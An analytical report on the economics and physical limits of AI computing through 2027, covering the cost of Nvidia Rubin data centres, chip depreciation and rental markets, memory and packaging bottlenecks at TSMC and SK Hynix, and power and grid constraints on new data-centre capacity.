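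For Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, 許, in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, reports Bernstein's estimate as 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, plus $15 billion for land, buildings and power. Each rack draws 220 kW, so together they use only 780 MW, and the remaining 220 MW presumably goes to cooling and other overheads. Scaling the site up to a full gigawatt of IT power raises the cost to about $60 billion. On the same basis as Epoch AI's $38 billion, then, a Rubin site costs nearly 60% more. (Foxconn's chairman quotes identical numbers in Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, but identical numbers are probably one estimate and not two.)

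Rubin may be worth its higher price. Bernstein puts a Rubin rack's processing rate at 3.5 times that of a Blackwell rack, which draws about 130 kW. Rubin therefore does about twice as much processing per watt for 1.6 times the money, or some 30% more per dollar. But the owner needs about $15 billion of revenue a year from a gigawatt of Rubin, compared with $9.4 billion for the GB200, assuming a five-year chip life and the same 12% cost of capital.

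### How long a chip lasts

A company spreads the cost of a chip over the chip's expected life, and each year's portion, called depreciation, reduces its reported profit. Hyperscalers generally assume a life of five or six years. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

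Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks these assumed lives are too long. In November 2025 he accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia now releases a new design roughly every year, and an unnamed Google architect had estimated that data-centre chips last only one to three years in service.

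The equipment in Epoch AI's gigawatt costs $24 billion. Depreciation is $4 billion a year if the owner spreads that over six years, and $8 billion a year over three. An owner who uses six years reports $4 billion more profit in each of the first three years, but still has $12 billion of equipment on its books when they end. If the chips are worthless by then, it has to write off all $12 billion. The company spent the cash when it bought the chips, so the depreciation period affects when the loss is reported but not whether the investment was sensible.

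So far, old chips have held their value far better than Burry's argument suggests. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched them, though the particular chips may be younger because Nvidia kept selling A100s after 2020. CoreWeave also said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, it immediately rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. The top figure may come from one unusual deal, which Nvidia has a strong incentive to mention.

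Andreessen Horowitz offered a broader comparison in October. According to Asianet Newsable, rents for every chip in the firm's data were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives the same 9% and 143% as rises since January, so one of the two accounts is probably wrong about what the figures measure. On either account, rents on old chips weren't falling as they would be expected to if the chips had a short useful life.

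Some of this strength comes from the buildings. An A100 system draws 6.5 kW and needs only air cooling, so it fits in a hall designed for about 20 kW per rack. A Blackwell rack needs 120 to 140 kW and liquid cooling. The owner of an old hall can keep the A100s or rebuild it, and until it is rebuilt, even a modest rent is better than leaving it empty. Blackwell chips in newer halls won't be as well protected, because an owner who already has liquid cooling and enough power could replace them much more easily.

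Whether it pays to replace older chips with Rubin depends on how much the site earns. SemiAnalysis modelled Rubin as bringing in 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 configuration, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. Filling a gigawatt with Rubin racks costs about $41 billion, or $11.5 billion a year over five years. If the old chips earn $20 billion a year, the switch adds $7.8 billion a year, which is less than it costs, so the owner should keep them. If they earn Huang's $40 billion, it adds $15.6 billion, and an owner who can't get more power should replace them even if they are new. High revenue therefore shortens a chip's life where power is scarce. This undermines the accounting assumption about useful life but doesn't hurt the owner, who would have earned back most of the original cost in about a year.

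### Who would take the spare capacity

If a company builds more than it needs, it may be able to rent out the rest. SpaceX, which now owns the data centres built for xAI's Grok models, has done this with capacity that looked excessive for Grok, renting it to competitors. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach $3.1 billion a month and that Google has a separate deal for about $920 million.

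This market showed some weakness in late November. SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic reportedly did not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others for around $5 an hour, below Ornn's market price of $6.53.

Musk replied that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips, while large clusters suitable for training were getting more expensive, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*. He was trying to rent out large clusters at the time. New Street Research, which has less at stake, also saw no collapse and thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* adds that new American limits on chip shipments have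 contributed to spare capacity in some Asian markets.

Even the reduced H200 price is far above cost. Using an earlier version of its model, based on H100 servers, Epoch AI estimated the full annual cost at $10.8 million per megawatt, or about $1.80 per chip per hour. A tenant paying $5 an hour would be paying almost three times that.

The more serious problem is that the tenants are in the same business as the owner. Renting to competitors works well when one company has overestimated its needs, but if customers across the industry stop buying AI services, the owner and its tenants will all have idle chips at once. Anthropic, one such tenant, provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and from early 2027 either side can cancel their agreement with 90 days' notice.

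### The comparison with telecom fibre

This is roughly what happened to telecom companies around 2000. They had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because of a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many more signals down each strand, so capacity grew even where no new cable was laid. After the crash, by common estimates, only about 5% of the fibre was in use, and in 2002 Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt.

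Buntz (2026) notes in *NVIDIA’s $68B quarter puts token economics at the center of R&D computing* that Burry compares Nvidia with Cisco, which sold equipment to the builders of the dot-com era. The resemblance is closest in financing. Cisco lent its customers money to buy its equipment, and Nvidia invests in AI developers that spend billions on its chips. Token counts may also be a counterpart to the dot-com era's inflated traffic figures. John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, says that capacity already exceeds demand and that providers give many tokens away in free products, which would inflate any demand forecast based on token counts.

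The comparison with fibre fails because most of the fibre had never carried a signal, while customers now pay more than they did in January to rent even six-year-old chips. Those higher rents are hard to reconcile with Lovelock's claim that a surplus already exists. A surplus of chips would probably also be smaller than the surplus of fibre and end sooner. With 5% of the fibre in use and traffic doubling annually, filling the rest would have taken more than four years, even if equipment had not improved. If half of all AI chips stood idle and demand doubled annually, customers would need them all within a year.

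But fibre lasts for decades, so whoever bought it cheaply from a bankrupt company could wait for traffic to catch up. Chips lose most of their value in that time. Of the $38 billion in Epoch AI's figure for a gigawatt of data centre capacity, $14 billion is for the building and its power supply, the only parts that would stay useful for long.

The builders are financially stronger this time because Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses, but that advantage is shrinking. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five largest hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

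## Whether enough chips and memory can be made

Companies can build too much AI computing capacity only if chipmakers supply enough chips. A handful of firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States control the three production steps that limit output. New plants take so long to start production that these firms have already made most of the decisions that determine how many chips they can make in 2027.

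### Three production steps

TSMC prints many copies of an AI processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory chips. TSMC then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon packed with short wires. It calls this packaging CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, and uses it because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and its memory.

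A finished chip needs all three, so the scarcest one sets the output:

$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\text{processors},\ \text{packages},\ \frac{\text{HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}}\right)$$

If plants can make processors for 10 million chips, package 9 million and supply memory for 7 million, buyers get 7 million chips. Doubling the packaging lines would add no chips, but 10% more memory would add 700,000.

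Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share fell to 80–85% after TSMC expanded, but by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all the world's HBM. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, because phones, PCs and networking equipment need those too. A chip designer that runs short of wafers can outbid phone makers, but it can't get much more HBM this way because almost none goes to buyers outside AI.

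Some of the growth in 2025 came from a one-time gain in memory supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that about 38% of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to the four designers. That figure is rough, since it includes unused capacity and any errors in the estimates. Much of this memory probably went to Chinese companies stockpiling before American export controls took effect. Going from 62% of the supply to nearly all of it would have given the four designers about 60% more memory even if production had stayed flat. Their memory supply can now grow only as fast as HBM production does.

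### What the suppliers are adding

TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and told investors in October that it had nearly 20 plants under construction, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Capacity for its newest process, N2, will more than double in 2027. But Nvidia's Rubin uses the older 3nm process, so the 3nm plants matter more for next year's AI chips.

| New 3nm plant | State in October 2026 | Production starts |
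|---|---|---|
| Tainan | on schedule | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona | building finished, equipment going in | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional plant | just announced | first half of 2028 |
| Japan | on schedule | 2028 |

A new plant takes TSMC roughly 15 to 20 months from announcement to first production, even in a place where it already operates, so a plant announced now will produce nothing in 2027. TSMC can convert existing lines sooner, and is already switching some 5nm equipment to 3nm.

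AI 2027 assumes chip production grows 1.65x a year. At that rate, by 2027 AI chips would need about 30% of 2025's advanced wafer capacity, up from 11%. New plants will cover part of the increase, and phone makers moving to N2 should free some 3nm capacity. Wafer supply could still limit production more than it did in 2025. TSMC's managers said in January that their wafer supply was already the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

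Packaging capacity is also short. TSMC still can't fully meet demand for CoWoS despite large expansions every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026). Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that in July TSMC welcomed rivals such as Intel into packaging, because their capacity helps it sell more wafers. The largest package in production is 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026). TSMC plans a version for 2028 that is 14 times that area and holds up to 20 HBM stacks. Each will use about two and a half times as much interposer as today's largest, so doubling packaging capacity won't necessarily double the number of chips.

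SK Hynix has almost half of the HBM market, according to the broker Nomura, cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). SK Hynix (2026) expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and its first plant at Yongin to enter full-scale operation in 2027. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that the company also expects to ship about 25% more DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third.

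SK Hynix expects the whole DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027, presumably by volume (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). If AI chip output is to grow by 65% with the same amount of memory in each chip, HBM's share of all DRAM has to rise by about a third. Memory makers can shift production to HBM, but servers also need ordinary DRAM. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK Hynix expects higher HBM4 prices in 2027 to narrow the gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. That suggests ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable, which gives memory makers less reason to switch.

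### How fast output has grown

Epoch AI published two growth rates in 2026 that look inconsistent. In January, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reported that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x). In October, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Both figures describe quarterly sales, and the difference comes mainly from the starting date. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production, additions grew about sixfold. The estimates that Epoch AI published in January add up to 91,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. One year of 6x growth and two years of 2.5x average out to

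$$(6 \times 2.5 \times 2.5)^{1/3} \approx 3.3$$

So the January figure (3.3x) is higher than the October one (2.5x) because it covers a longer period that includes the surge of 2023, not because growth slowed between those months. The January data may also exaggerate the trend a little, because they list only Nvidia and Google chips before 2024. AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear that year and account for a quarter of the total in its first three months.

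Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

Epoch AI found that total capacity grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, which allows a rough check on sales growth. If sales rose steadily during 2025, chip makers sold about 5 million of that year's 13 million H100e in the first half. For capacity to grow 2.6x, they must have sold about 10 million in the first half of 2026, only about 2.1x as many as a year earlier. The 2.1x figure comes from subtracting rounded numbers and could easily be off by 0.2 or 0.3, but it points towards a slowdown.

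Shipments of Google's TPU chips, however, are growing quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Because the newer chips are more powerful, their combined processing power doubled to 2 million H100e. All the companies in the January data together sold about 1.4 million H100e in the third quarter of 2024. Broadcom has also begun production shipments of the next version, the TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. But the doubling in TPU processing power is weak evidence about the world total, because memory is scarce and a memory stack used in a TPU can't be used in an Nvidia chip.

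### How long the memory shortage lasts

SK Hynix expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030. Its managers said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029.

The contracts behind this claim cover less than it implies. Long-term agreements with 14 large customers take up a little over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the company counts orders still under discussion towards the rest. The agreements usually last five years and include deposits, so the customers who have signed probably want the memory. The claim about doubled demand is weaker, because a customer who fears a shortage can ask SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the same memory, and all three will count the request.

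Prices are better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM than in the second, and the average price it charged rose nearly 30%. Its operating margin was 80%, up from 47% a year earlier. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and lithography machines.

But an 80% margin is also a good reason to doubt that the shortage will last until 2030. Memory makers have repeatedly expanded during booms and then had to sell at a loss, and SK Hynix plans to invest significantly more in 2027. Its managers say that new plants won't increase supply proportionally, because newer processes are harder to run and HBM takes more resources to make. They may be right, but they also benefit if customers believe them, since a customer who expects a long shortage is more likely to sign a five-year contract.

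The disagreement matters more for the end of the decade than for 2027. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. Business Standard reported that Gartner's November forecast for 2027 includes rising server prices, partly because of what Gartner calls "memflation".

According to SK Hynix, some chip designers are moving from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones so that they can build more chips from a limited supply of memory. Twenty-four dies make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer stacks, so the same dies could equip 50% more chips if TSMC could package them. Each chip would have a third less memory, although larger dies in HBM4E, the next generation, should make up much of the difference. A forecast in H100e would count the extra chips in full, even though chips with less memory can serve fewer long requests at once.

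### More dollars for the same chips

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 (range 48–56%) to 63% in late 2025 (range 60–67%). The ranges reflect uncertainty about the cost of memory. Part of the increase came from newer chips carrying more memory, rather than from higher memory prices. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 GB, more than twice as much as the H200.

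Higher memory prices are different, because they raise spending without adding anything. If memory makes up a share $s$ of a chip's cost and its price is multiplied by $m$, the cost of the chip is multiplied by

$$1 + s(m-1)$$

If HBM makes up 63% of the cost of a chip's components, doubling its price would raise that cost by 63%. If Nvidia and the other designers kept the same percentage margin, chip prices would also rise 63%. If they passed on only the extra dollars, chip prices would rise by HBM's share of the selling price. That share was about 16% in 2025, when the four designers spent about $32 billion on HBM and buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips.

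Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81%, from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027. If server prices rose in line with chip prices, buying the same servers in 2027 as in 2026 would cost about $610 billion in the milder case and $860 billion in the harsher one. The table shows how much growth in computing power Gartner's forecast would allow if, apart from these price rises, price-performance kept improving by 49% a year.

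| If HBM prices double in 2027 and designers | Price increase | Growth in servers bought, at 2026 prices | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| absorb the whole cost | none | 1.8x | 2.7x |
| pass on the extra dollars | 16% | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| keep their percentage margin | 63% | 1.1x | 1.7x |

The doubling is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out the ordinary DRAM in servers, which has also become more expensive. Still, the same $957 billion could buy 1.7 to 2.7 times as much compute as in 2026.

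Microsoft's outlook for $190 billion of capital spending already includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Meta raised its 2026 capital spending range by $10 billion for the same reason. Investors who read those increases as extra computing capacity will overestimate how much is being added, because part of the increase covers higher prices.

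### Which projections for 2027 hold up

The table below starts with the 13 million H100e sold in 2025 and the total of 20 million at the end of that year. Its last case assumes 2.1x growth in 2026, as estimated above, and 8–24% growth in 2027, as implied by UBS's forecast that non-memory spending will fall that year.

| Growth in yearly output | Made in 2026 (million H100e) | Made in 2027 (million H100e) | Total, end of 2027 (million H100e) |
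|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 43 | 142 | 205 |
| 2.5x | 33 | 81 | 134 |
| 2.1x | 27 | 57 | 105 |
| 2.1x, then 8–24% | 27 | 29–34 | 77–81 |
| AI 2027's projection | 25 | 60 | 100 |

AI 2027's projection is plausible. Chip makers would reach its total of 100 million if they doubled their yearly output in both 2026 and 2027, which is slower than any growth Epoch AI has measured. Growth of 3.3x looks unachievable because chip makers would have to repeat the surge of 2023 while memory is scarce.

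Rubin is the best reason to think output can double again in 2027 even if the supply of DRAM grows by only a quarter. If half the chips made in 2027 were Rubins and the rest were Blackwells, the average chip would do 2.25 times as much computing as a Blackwell, going by Bernstein's 3.5-fold gain per rack. Output in H100e could then be more than double that of an all-Blackwell year with the same number of chips. This assumes that a Rubin needs about as much memory as a Blackwell and that TSMC can supply enough 3nm wafers. A delay to Rubin would make the bottom case in the table much more likely.

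Shipments in the first half of 2027 should show which case is right. If output keeps growing 2.5x a year, chip makers will sell about 31 million H100e in those six months. At 2.1x they will sell about 22 million, and in the UBS case about 16 million. Counts of Rubin chips and HBM shipped would help explain the result. Dollar sales would be much less useful, because higher memory prices could raise both Nvidia's and SK Hynix's revenue even if they shipped no more than before.

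## Whether power and data centres will be ready in time

Even in the slowest case for chip production, owners will have to find electricity, cooling and buildings for more than 55 million new H100e in 2026 and 2027 before the chips can earn any revenue.

### From chips to gigawatts

Most power forecasts multiply the same few inputs:

$$\text{electricity per year} = N \times w \times c \times u \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}$$

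Here $N$ is the number of chips, $w$ is the power each one draws, including its share of the server and network, $c$ allows for cooling and other site equipment, and $u$ is average use as a share of the maximum. The first three give the capacity a site needs, in gigawatts, and $u$ is used to convert that capacity into electricity used, usually in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

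*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that an H100 needs about 1,500 W, including its share of the server and network. Cooling and other site loads add 10–30%. A million H100s therefore need about 1.8 GW, and at 70% average use they consume 11 TWh a year. GB200s with the same total processing power need only about 1 GW.

The 70% utilisation assumption matters because two forecasts with the same electricity use can still differ by about half in how many gigawatts must be built. EPRI cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecast that data centres will use 6.7–12% of US electricity in 2028. EPRI's table lists this as 45–90 GW of capacity in one column and 74–132 GW in the next. At 2023's total consumption, the percentages amount to an average draw of 31–55 GW, which fits the lower range if data centres run at 60–70% of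 capacity and the higher range if they run at about 40%.

### What each forecast covers

Published forecasts also describe very different things. EPRI's best-known figure is for the power needed by a single training run. The forecast divides 4.2x annual growth in training compute by annual gains in efficiency (1.33x to 1.52x) and growth in the length of runs (1.1x to 1.2x), so power grows about 2.3x to 2.9x a year from roughly 100 MW in early 2025. The historical rate was 2.2x. The forecast is higher mainly because it assumes that developers will lengthen their runs more slowly and buy bigger clusters to compensate. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, and Epoch AI notes that the forecast doesn't model in detail whether anyone can supply the power.

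In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, forecast the power needs of all AI worldwide, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The International Energy Agency (IEA) instead covers all data centres, including those that store photos and run payrolls. It expects their electricity consumption to roughly double by 2030, according to its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Enlit World reports how much of that total is for AI-focused sites. *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's 2026 forecast by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, covers all data centres in the United States and includes cryptocurrency mining.

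| Forecast | What it covers | Forecast for 2027 or 2028 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | one training run | 1–2 GW (2028) | 4–16 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | all AI, United States | | 30–70 GW |
| RAND, 2025 | all AI, worldwide | 68 GW (2027) | up to 327 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused data centres, worldwide | | 465 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 | all data centres, worldwide | | 950 TWh |
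| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | all data centres, United States | 6.7–12% of electricity (2028) | |
| Blanford and colleagues, 2026 | all data centres, United States | | 56–132 GW, 9–17% of electricity |

RAND's method has held up well so far. RAND put AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 and expected another 10 GW to be needed that year, for a total of about 21 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW. Between 60% and 80% of them were operating, so the chips in use probably needed 18 to 24 GW.

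The IEA forecasts that AI will use 465 TWh in 2030, which at 70% utilization corresponds to about 76 GW of capacity, less than a quarter of RAND's upper figure. The chips already on order would need about that much by the end of 2027. Chips sold by the end of 2025 account for 30 GW. If output grew 2.1x in 2026, the 27 million H100e made that year would add about 27 GW, assuming nearly all are Blackwells or similar. Output in 2027 might be 29 to 57 million H100e. If three-quarters of it comes from Rubin chips, which do about twice as much work per watt, it would add 18 to 36 GW. The total would be 75 to 93 GW, before subtracting chips that owners have retired or not yet installed.

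Some of the gap may come from definitions, since AI chips are also housed in buildings that the IEA might not class as AI-focused. Lower average use would explain some more. If these don't explain the whole gap, either many chips will wait for power or the IEA will have to raise its forecast. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps the central outlook close to the 2025 version because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. EPRI also had to account for bottlenecks, but its 2026 projections were about 60% higher than its 2024 projections.

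### What builders have finished

The largest sites have grown on or near schedule. Epoch AI's June 2026 list put the record for computing power in one data centre at 760,000 H100e, up from 80,000 in August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to reach 1.1 million in July, and by November Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described it as the world's largest. The record for computing power doubles about every seven months, and the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. This implies that each watt does about 1.4 times as much computing every year, which is close to the 40% that EPRI reports for leading chips.

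The largest additions still to come on the June list are these:

| Site | Main user | Expected | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| Crusoe Abilene expansion | Microsoft | November 2027 | 1.5 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not given | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | January 2028 | 2.0 million |
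| New Carlisle | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1.7 million |
| Google Fort Wayne | Google DeepMind | April 2028 | 1.4 million |

No site on the list breaks Colossus 2's record for fifteen months. A seven-month doubling would put the record at about 3.9 million H100e in October 2027 and 5.2 million in January 2028, so even if every site opens on time, the record will fall behind its trend. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion it doubles about every ten months. (A project that nobody had spotted in June could change this, of course.)

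The sites on the list are due to add about 14.5 million H100e between the end of 2026 and 1 January 2028, nearly 13 million of it in the last four months. If those projects ran four months late, most of the list's new capacity for 2027 would arrive in 2028, so a forecast for the end of 2027 depends a lot on what happens that autumn. Smaller sites would soften the effect of a delay, because they take less time to build and many that will open in 2027 probably weren't visible in June 2026.

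EPRI's August 2025 paper listed the dates that companies were then giving, which allows a small check on how late projects of this size usually run.

| Site | Plan in August 2025 | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 1.2 GW during 2026 | half of its planned 1 million H100e running in May, the rest due in November |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 450 MW during 2025 | 470,000 H100e by December 2025 |
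| Hyperion (Meta) | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 | first phase of 1.7 GW due by early 2028 |
| Microsoft Wisconsin | 1.5 GW in 2027, perhaps cancelled or delayed | 890,000 H100e due in February 2027, or roughly 0.9 GW |

Three of the four are on time or within a few months of it. That's a good record for construction, but these were the best-funded and most firmly planned projects of 2025. The June list also includes five Stargate sites for OpenAI, in Ohio, Michigan, Texas, New Mexico and Wisconsin. None of them has chips running or a date for the first ones. They may well be progressing normally, since builders broke ground on them recently and Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt site can take up to two years even without setbacks.

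A training run is less exposed to these delays than total capacity is. At EPRI's central growth rate of 2.6x a year, the largest run would draw about 0.7 GW in early 2027 and 1.8 GW a year later. Colossus 2 could already house the 0.7 GW run.

### How much of the pipeline gets built

Most planned data centres never get as far as the one in Abilene. Blanford and colleagues sort American projects into those under construction, in advanced planning and in early planning, then vary how many in each group get finished. Their range for 2030 (56 to 132 GW) is wide mostly because nobody knows how many of the early plans are serious. They recommend treating announced capacity as an indicator of the pipeline, not a forecast of peak demand, because sites fill up gradually and many supply some of their own power.

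The same caution applies to power plants. RAND counted plans for about 300 GW of new American generating capacity by 2030, half of it connected to the grid and half on data-centre sites, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). RAND reduced this to 82 GW, with 33 GW on the grid and 49 GW on site, after allowing for projects that developers will abandon, old plants that will close and plants that can't run on demand. A solar farm that gets built can still contribute little on a winter evening, so the 82 GW doesn't mean that only 27% of the planned capacity will be completed. Data centres will also have to share the 82 GW with other users, including factories and electric cars.

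That may still be enough for AI through 2027. By the calculation above, the chips made in 2026 and 2027 need 45 to 63 GW worldwide. The American share is between half and three-quarters. EPRI assumes the lower figure and cites the higher one from a dataset of large AI clusters. So the United States needs roughly 20 to 50 GW in two years. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* puts the country's spare generating capacity at about 70 GW even in the hours when supply is tightest, though it warns that data centres face much stricter limits than the national total would imply.

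Spare capacity in one state is of little use to a data centre in another. Blanford and colleagues expect data centres to use 39–57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. RAND found that most planned grid additions are in ERCOT, the Texas system, and that some other regions could lose more capacity than they gain.

### Why connections take so long

A data centre that draws as much power as a city can overload lines many miles away. Before a utility connects one, engineers study what the new load would do to the network, and then someone has to pay for and build the upgrades. New power plants wait for similar studies. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) describes these as slow, manual and expensive, and estimates how much capacity reforms could release by 2030:

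| Reform | Capacity released by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and use of federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Better connection rules, including sharing existing plants' connections | 65–130 GW |
| Technology that gets more out of existing lines | 0–7 GW or more |
| Using backup and on-site generators in emergencies | 11–106 GW |

RAND's total of 92–297 GW adds up the low estimates for each reform and, separately, the high estimates. But RAND also argues that the reforms depend on one another, because a faster permit does little for a plant that then waits years to connect to the grid. The low total therefore seems a better guide if governments adopt only some of the reforms. Little of this capacity would arrive before 2028 anyway.

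Equipment shortages are the other cause of delay. A large site needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level servers can use, and a site that makes its own power needs turbines. Enlit World reports that the IEA lists gas turbines among the supply chains under strain. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) wrote that new generating capacity was some years away and that manufacturers had a five-year backlog.

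### Ways round the queue

Builders who can't wait for a grid connection often burn gas on site. xAI got its first Colossus site, of 140 MW, running quickly this way, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). In Epoch AI's model, electricity for a gigawatt site costs $0.6 billion a year, while the chips and building cost about $8.5 billion a year whether or not the site has power. An owner could pay three times the usual price for electricity, an extra $1.2 billion a year, and still be much better off than one whose finished site had no power for a year.

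On-site turbines can pollute the air for people living nearby. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels near xAI's site spiked after the turbines arrived, and the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Factories can also make only so many turbines, so companies that avoid the wait for a grid connection have to wait for turbines instead.

Data centres could also stay on the grid but use less power when demand peaks. Utilities plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time they have power to spare. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the existing American grid would have room for another 76 GW. The cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. A gigawatt site costs $9.4 billion a year in total, so 22 hours of its time is worth about $24 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of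 a year's delay.

Not all data centres cut their power use when the grid is strained, partly for technical reasons. A training run uses thousands of chips in step, so it can't shed a tenth of its load as easily as an aluminium smelter can. Inference is more flexible because a company can send requests to another region. The cuts also have to be orderly. In July 2024 a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia made 60 data centres disconnect at once, leaving grid operators with a sudden surplus of 1,500 MW, TechRepublic reports. Batteries would help a site stay connected during a disturbance, and the IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 GW of them worldwide by 2030. RAND assumes no flexibility in its 82 GW figure, so the figure is probably cautious in this respect.

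Developers can also split a training run between sites. Google has trained its Gemini models in more than one metropolitan area and, according to EPRI, has linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites have to exchange model updates constantly, which requires a lot of fibre, and delays make training somewhat less efficient. Splitting a run lets a developer use several medium-sized grid connections instead of one enormous one, but it doesn't reduce the total power needed. It is mostly a convenience through 2027 but may be necessary by 2030, since the largest American power plant can generate only about 7 GW.

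Power is therefore more a source of delay and extra cost in 2027 than a hard limit on compute. The worst outcome for the forecasts would be delays of a few months at several of the giant sites due that autumn, which could leave 5 to 10 million H100e of chips idle at the end of the year.

### The forecasts of 1999

People have made alarming forecasts about computers and electricity before. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy could need half the grid within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the calculation and found the 8% figure about eight times too high. One error was that Huber and Mills allowed about 1,000 W for a computer and its accessories, several times what ordinary machines drew. In 2023, data centres used 4.4% of American electricity.

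For much of the 2010s, computing grew enormously but its electricity use rose only slightly. Companies moved their work from underused office servers to large cloud data centres, where one machine could do the work of several. The new sites also used much less electricity for cooling.

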